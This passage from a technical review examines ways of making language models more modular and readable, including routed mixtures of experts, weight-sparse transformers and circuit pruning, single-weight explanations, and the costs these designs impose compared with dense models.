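Their experiments used 10 to 40 kinds of fact and up to nine experts, with one expert active for each token. The task labels improved accuracy over plain training in 14 of the 16 combinations with more than one expert. The average gain was 1.1 points, and gains were larger with more experts. With nine experts, accuracy averaged 91.0% with the labels and 88.8% without them. Load balancing alone did not produce a similar improvement.

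These are modest gains in a tiny model, whose single layer represents each token with only 30 numbers. The task also favours separation. Knowing where a school is helps little with an unrelated kind of fact, so there was little transfer for separation to prevent, as in the artificial tasks with random rules. The result is encouraging for labels that match independent bodies of knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about skills that build on each other, such as arithmetic and physics.

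Neuroscience is another possible source of categories. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues' *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), which *NeuReasoner* (2026) cites, proposes modular reasoning with brain-like specialization. Brain networks are a riskier choice than languages, since some of the brain's divisions may result from physical limits on wiring that artificial networks don't have.

### Specialization without named categories

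If experts benefit from any clear division of labour, that division may not need to make sense to people. Several researchers have encouraged experts to specialize without choosing their specialties for them.

*ModuleFormer* (2023) splits both the feed-forward and the attention layers into experts. Its training objective rewards high mutual information between tokens and experts. The paper compared the method only with dense models. When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce it for their work on EMO, it did no better than a standard mixture of experts, and its performance dropped sharply when they kept fewer than 40% of the experts. This may be because a router can satisfy the objective by sorting common words, which makes the experts more distinct without concentrating each subject in a few of them.

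Other methods have improved prediction. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) penalized experts for responding similarly to the same token and rewarded the router for sending tokens along consistent routes from one layer to the next. Together, these changes lowered perplexity by up to about 2.7%.

In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) made each block of four consecutive layers share one set of router weights. Neighbouring layers represent a token in similar ways, so a shared router tends to send it to corresponding experts. In models with 0.9 billion parameters, sharing routers reduced perplexity from 12.91 to 12.29, which lowers the loss by about 0.05 nats per token. Tokens that followed the same route were often of one linguistic type, such as punctuation or people's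 names, but this was also true with separate routers.

The advantage persisted at 16 billion parameters, where the model with shared routers did better on 10 of 12 tests and averaged 50.3, compared with 48.4 for the model with separate routers. But Gu and colleagues trained both models without a balancing loss. In their smaller models, removing that loss had made training with separate routers more erratic, so the larger comparison may overstate the benefit of sharing.

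These gains are a reason to be cautious about crediting the human categories. If an experiment compares assigned experts only with a standard router, we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the categories and how much from more consistent routing. Falke and colleagues, for example, didn't test an equally consistent division that ignored language.

Gu and colleagues also varied how strictly they imposed the shared routes. When blocks of eight layers shared router weights, perplexity was 12.53. When the layers in each block had to make identical choices, it rose to 13.34, worse than with no sharing. A router with fixed random weights did worst, at 16.14. As with the eight languages, partly constraining the router worked better than fully constraining it.

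## Models trained so that people can read their circuits

A label such as "Thai" or "health" describes the text an expert handles, but not how the expert turns that text into a prediction. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that computation. Researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, and circuits, which are small groups of connected units that carry out one behaviour. Both are hard to find in an ordinary language model because most of its neurons respond to many unrelated things. Some researchers therefore constrain the network during training to make it readable, but this usually reduces its capability or requires more computation.

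### Why readable neurons are expensive

The leading explanation for unreadable neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space. If each of a layer's 100 neurons stands for a different feature, the layer holds 100 features, and a person can read them neuron by neuron. The layer can hold more if the features' directions are not quite at right angles, as long as only a few features are active at once.

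The simplest case has three features in two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network measures how far the current activity points along that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero gives the right answer. If the first two are active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel and every reading is 0.

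Larger layers have far more room. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, describe a way to choose d² directions for d neurons, where d is a power of two, so that no two overlap by more than

2/√d + 1/d

For 128 neurons, this gives 16,384 directions with overlaps of at most about 0.185. If three features are active at strength 1, the reading for each is at least 1 − 2 × 0.185 = 0.63, while the reading for any other feature is at most about 0.55. A threshold of 0.6 therefore always identifies the three active features. With four active features, this guarantee no longer holds. Every neuron takes part in every feature, so no neuron has a meaning by itself.

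In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model with readable neurons, then trained a dense layer to imitate one of its layers. Each dense neuron combined about 150 of the readable ones. A designer who wants one feature per neuron must therefore either give up many features or use many more neurons.

### Forcing almost every weight to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, constrained the connections instead. They trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights kept at zero, so that a concept could not easily spread across many neurons. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in these models has a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

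Training works like this:

1. The optimizer updates every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero.
3. The share it keeps starts at 100% and falls steadily to the target over the first half of training.

A weight at zero can become nonzero again if a single update makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues also set three-quarters of the activations to zero. They left one component dense, a table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights did not have to store this information.

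Nothing in this procedure asks for modules, so the experiment tests whether extreme sparsity is enough to make functions separate by themselves.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the matching type of quotation mark. Another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, since Python adds to them in different ways.

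For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They divided the model into nodes, such as single neurons and single attention channels, and gave each node an adjustable number that determined whether it stayed. They adjusted these numbers to lower the task loss plus a penalty for every node kept. They froze each deleted node at its average activity on ordinary code. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

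A circuit's size here is its number of edges, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

Part of this difference comes from counting edges. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model may have 20. The edge count is a reasonable measure of how much a person has to follow, but it doesn't show that the sparse model uses one-sixteenth as many neurons.

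The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges, which is small enough to describe completely. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it raises the probability of the matching mark. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges, including the nine that the circuit uses.

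A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects open brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar capability also failed on such lists. The successful prediction is better evidence than a simple circuit diagram because it concerned the whole model, not just the pruned circuit.

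The second circuit was also much harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 edges, and the parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They explained three circuits, each with about a day's work, and chose the tasks for these circuits because they looked simple.

### What the zeros cost

For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero raises the loss and makes the circuits smaller. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same reduces both the loss and the size of the circuits. The larger model can represent everything the smaller one can, and it has more places to put its connections. More training data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

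The main drawback is that Gao and colleagues' sparse models need an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. The moderate sparsity in the earlier scaling studies required far less computation, but those models kept a quarter or half of their weights, while Gao and colleagues' models keep one in 1,000.

Part of the inefficiency comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other circuits. A program that skips scattered zeros has to use the slower circuits, so it must avoid about 94% of the work to match the speed of the faster ones. Gao and colleagues found that skipping zeros helped only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Training also needs a gradient for every weight, including the zeros, to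 decide which zeros should become nonzero again. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement, but they don't expect networks with scattered zeros ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes this as a challenge.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

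In 2026 another researcher repeated the experiment with transformers trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, this time counted in nodes, so the original finding doesn't depend entirely on counting edges. The advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks, choosing between a full stop and a question mark. The researcher also found reasons to doubt that the pruned circuits are faithful, meaning that they do the task in the same way as the full model.

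The first problem was that pruning could find a circuit for a nonsense task that the model had no reason to have learned. The real task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. In the nonsense version, the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The real task needed about ten nodes, and a circuit of only about 30 nodes got over 95% of the nonsense task right.

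Some pruned circuits also worked differently from the full model. One attention head attended back to the name in the full model but attended equally to every word in the pruned circuit. This worked only because the remaining nodes hardly responded to anything except names. Another node responded to men's names in the full model and to women's names in the pruned circuit.

The clearest failure involved sentences about two people, in which the last word had to match the sex of the first person. During pruning, the two people were always of opposite sex, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's sex or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same sex, so it could not have relied on the second method. Pruning often found a circuit that got nearly all of the same-sex sentences wrong. The result depended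 on the random start.

Pruning may produce such results by exploiting normalization, a step that rescales a layer's activity to a standard size. Suppose the full model's activity has a size of 20, of which 10 points towards the right answer. After rescaling, the signal for the right answer is 0.5. If pruning leaves a total of 2, of which 1 points towards that answer, the rescaled signal is still 0.5, although nine-tenths of the original evidence is gone. When the researcher kept the full model's scale during pruning, the circuits became much larger, and their performance on new sentences improved in one model but worsened in another.

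These results are evidence against the pruning method more than against sparse training, as the researcher acknowledges. The replication also mostly froze deleted nodes at zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average activity. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name then needed about 100 nodes, which is less impressive.

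Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that they found much harder to satisfy. It requires that if a node supposedly doesn't matter, the node's value can be replaced with any value it takes on ordinary text, not only with its average. In defence of their method, they argue that unusual activity is more likely to harm a circuit than to help it. They also deleted each circuit from the full model and found that performance on the task collapsed.

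That second check shows that the full model depends on those nodes, but not that it uses them the way the circuit does. For example, the head that attended to the name could be necessary in the full model and still work differently after pruning. The successful prediction about long lists is stronger evidence, but it covers only one circuit.

One proposed remedy is to delete random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, or subsets chosen to do the most damage. If two nodes contribute +3 and −3 to an answer, deleting both changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Deleting only one would change the answer and show that the node matters. It is still unclear whether sparse models would keep their large advantage in circuit size under a stricter method like this.

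### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked when each weight matters across all the text that a model normally processes, rather than on tasks they chose.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed up to 100 short rules describing those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule held, and then only where it didn't. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule holds leaves a rise of 0.0001, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't hold leaves a rise of 0.0009, that recovers 10%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.10, which is 0.90.

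A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. Without the second condition, a rule that was always true could recover everything and explain nothing. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Same text that suggested the rule | One new text | Reliably across ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
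| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives the share of explainable weights as 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These figures correspond to the more lenient test on one new text. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. On the strictest test, the share of explainable weights was about six times as large in the sparse story model as in the dense one.

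Dense models are at a disadvantage here because they spread their computation over many more weights, and a single weight seldom has a large effect. This makes them harder for a person to read, but they may still have an orderly structure in some other form. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation of this kind, though Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their rules could refer only to nearby words and so would miss a weight that responds to meaning.

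### Other designs and their costs

Sparse activity is a less demanding constraint than sparse wiring. The readable model in the superposition experiment has 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer, and on each token it sets all but the eight most active to zero. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each neuron and then use the description to predict when the neuron would be active. The predictions were 87% accurate, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. A dense model with as many neurons scored 67%, so most of the improvement came from sparse activity rather than from having more neurons.

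Korznikov and colleagues' model had 8,192 neurons per layer, eight times as many as the dense model with the same loss. They suggest that the extra width need not be a serious drawback, because mixture-of-experts models routinely expand their feed-forward layers without a matching increase in computation. Their own model doesn't avoid the extra computation, because it has to compute all 8,192 activities before choosing eight.

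The ParityTransformer, an attempt to avoid this problem, uses the set of d² overlapping directions described above. Before each feed-forward layer, it rewrites the activity as a combination of a few features from this very large fixed set. It searches for them in stages, examining only features related to those already chosen, and calculates each direction when needed instead of storing it. The feed-forward layer receives only this combination, so it can't use information that is missing from the features.

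Mack and colleagues trained this design at 205 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The larger model needed 6.7 times as many tokens as a dense model to reach about the same loss, and each token took 1.22 times as long, so training took about eight times as long overall. For the smaller model, the factors were 9.4 and 1.47, so training took about 14 times as long. The design is more practical than extreme weight sparsity, but not clearly more readable than a dense model analysed afterwards with a sparse autoencoder. Its built-in features gave better control over the model's answers in three tests, but scored 0.80 on automatic descriptions, compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of autoencoder. The attention layers remained as hard to read as before.

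Brain-inspired modular training is closer to enforced modularity in the usual sense. Liu and colleagues penalize long connections, as in the experiments on simulated evolution, but they also swap neurons within a layer whenever that shortens the connections. Gradient descent can't make these swaps by itself, because it would have to pass through many worse arrangements to move a neuron to a better place. When the network was trained to compute two formulas with no inputs in common, it split into two separate parts that are visible in a drawing of its weights.

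The parts are not always so easy to interpret. One network learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59, and it appeared to combine votes from three modules to get the answer. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so studying one module alone would reveal little about how the network gets the right answer.

Liu and colleagues say their method reduces performance modestly or not at all. Three of their eight tasks stayed at 100% accuracy, and accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, which is a third more errors. On the other four, the increase in loss ranged from 28% to almost elevenfold, but the losses were already so small that even the largest increase left a close fit. The method showed no drop in performance only on tasks that the network already performed perfectly, where accuracy could not reveal a small loss of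 ability.

A penalty can also encourage clusters directly. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* reports that this reduces the accuracy of simple fully connected networks only slightly.

The reported penalties in the table are not all in the same units, because some researchers matched the loss and measured the extra resources, while others kept the network the same and measured the drop in accuracy.

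| Design | Size | Baseline | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Dense model of similar capability | 100–1,000 times the computation |
| Fixed sparse features (Mack and colleagues) | 205 million and 1.3 billion parameters | Dense model with loss within 1% | 8–14 times the training cost |
| Sparse activity (Korznikov and colleagues) | Five layers, 256 numbers per token | Dense model with equal loss | Eight times as many feed-forward neurons |
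| Distance penalty (Liu and colleagues) | Networks trainable on a laptop | Same task without the method | Digits: 98.5% to 98.0% |
| Clustering penalty (*Clusterability in Neural Networks*) | Simple fully connected networks | Ordinary training | Little loss of accuracy |

Mixtures of experts are already divided into separate experts, but a single expert may still handle several unrelated topics. To address this, *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) proposes MoE-X, whose router favours experts with more interpretable activity instead of choosing them for performance alone. When the most interpretable expert is not the most useful one, the model has to sacrifice some interpretability or some performance.

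Cloud and colleagues' gradient routing works differently because it leaves the network's calculations unchanged. The designer gives each unit a number m between 0 and 1 for each piece of training data, and the unit passes on

h′ = m·h + (1 − m)·sg(h)

Here h is the unit's ordinary activity, and sg again blocks only the error signal. The result equals h whatever m is. But if m is 0 for a data point, no error signal goes back through the unit, so the data point doesn't train the unit's incoming weights.

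The extra computation is negligible, so any drop in performance comes from how the model learns. Each region trains on only part of the data and learns nothing from the rest, unless the designer lets some data train both regions. Shi and colleagues' separately trained experts performed worse than a jointly trained model on equal data, which suggests that this loss can be substantial, though their method separates the parts more strictly.

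Gradient routing also makes networks readable, but in a more limited way. People know which part of the network holds what it learned from certain data, so they can remove it more easily. But the circuits inside that part may be as hard to read as those in any dense network.

### Whether any of these designs is free

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, that models can be interpretable and still perform competitively. They also list a drawback for every family of designs they cover, and for explicit modules the drawback is that routing can complicate training and limit what the whole network can express.

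Whether a readable model "matches" a dense one depends on how hard the researchers tried to improve the dense one. The ParityTransformer matches its dense baseline on standard tests, which Mack and colleagues take as a sign that the design has no obvious limit on its performance. But they trained their own model on 20 billion tokens and stopped training the larger baseline at 3 billion so that the losses would match. They state this openly and count it as a drawback, but a reader who saw only the test scores could easily conclude that readability had no drawbacks.

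Tuning also complicates these comparisons. Gao and colleagues searched for a good learning rate in every experiment, which makes their estimate of the disadvantage more credible. Korznikov and colleagues trained all 35 of their models with the same learning-rate schedule, which may suit some widths and levels of sparsity better than others, so the factor of eight could be too high or too low. Liu and colleagues changed the strength of their penalty in stages during training, and report one result with the method and one without it for each task. None of these comparisons shows that a readable design performs as well as a dense model given the same computation and an equally thorough search for good settings. EMO, which was designed to make subjects removable rather than circuits readable, came closer than any of them, but it was still slightly worse than a standard mixture.

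A cheaper option may be to leave training alone and look for sparse structure afterwards. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a trained weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A·B

Each of the new units between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so a person can follow it much as they would a neuron in a sparse model. The method needed less than 1% of the data that competing methods use to train their replacements. When the replacements were equally accurate, its circuits also had fewer active connections than theirs.

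Yan and colleagues replaced single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters, far larger than any readable sparse model. When they replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in the much smaller GPT-2, the errors accumulated, so they had to train the nonzero values further. They judged their circuits mainly by freezing all other units at their average activity, so the doubts about faithfulness apply here too.

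Gao and colleagues tried a more compute-intensive way to connect sparse and dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a translation between their activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The dense model evidently had a usable direction for quotation mark type, although no one had constrained its training to produce one.
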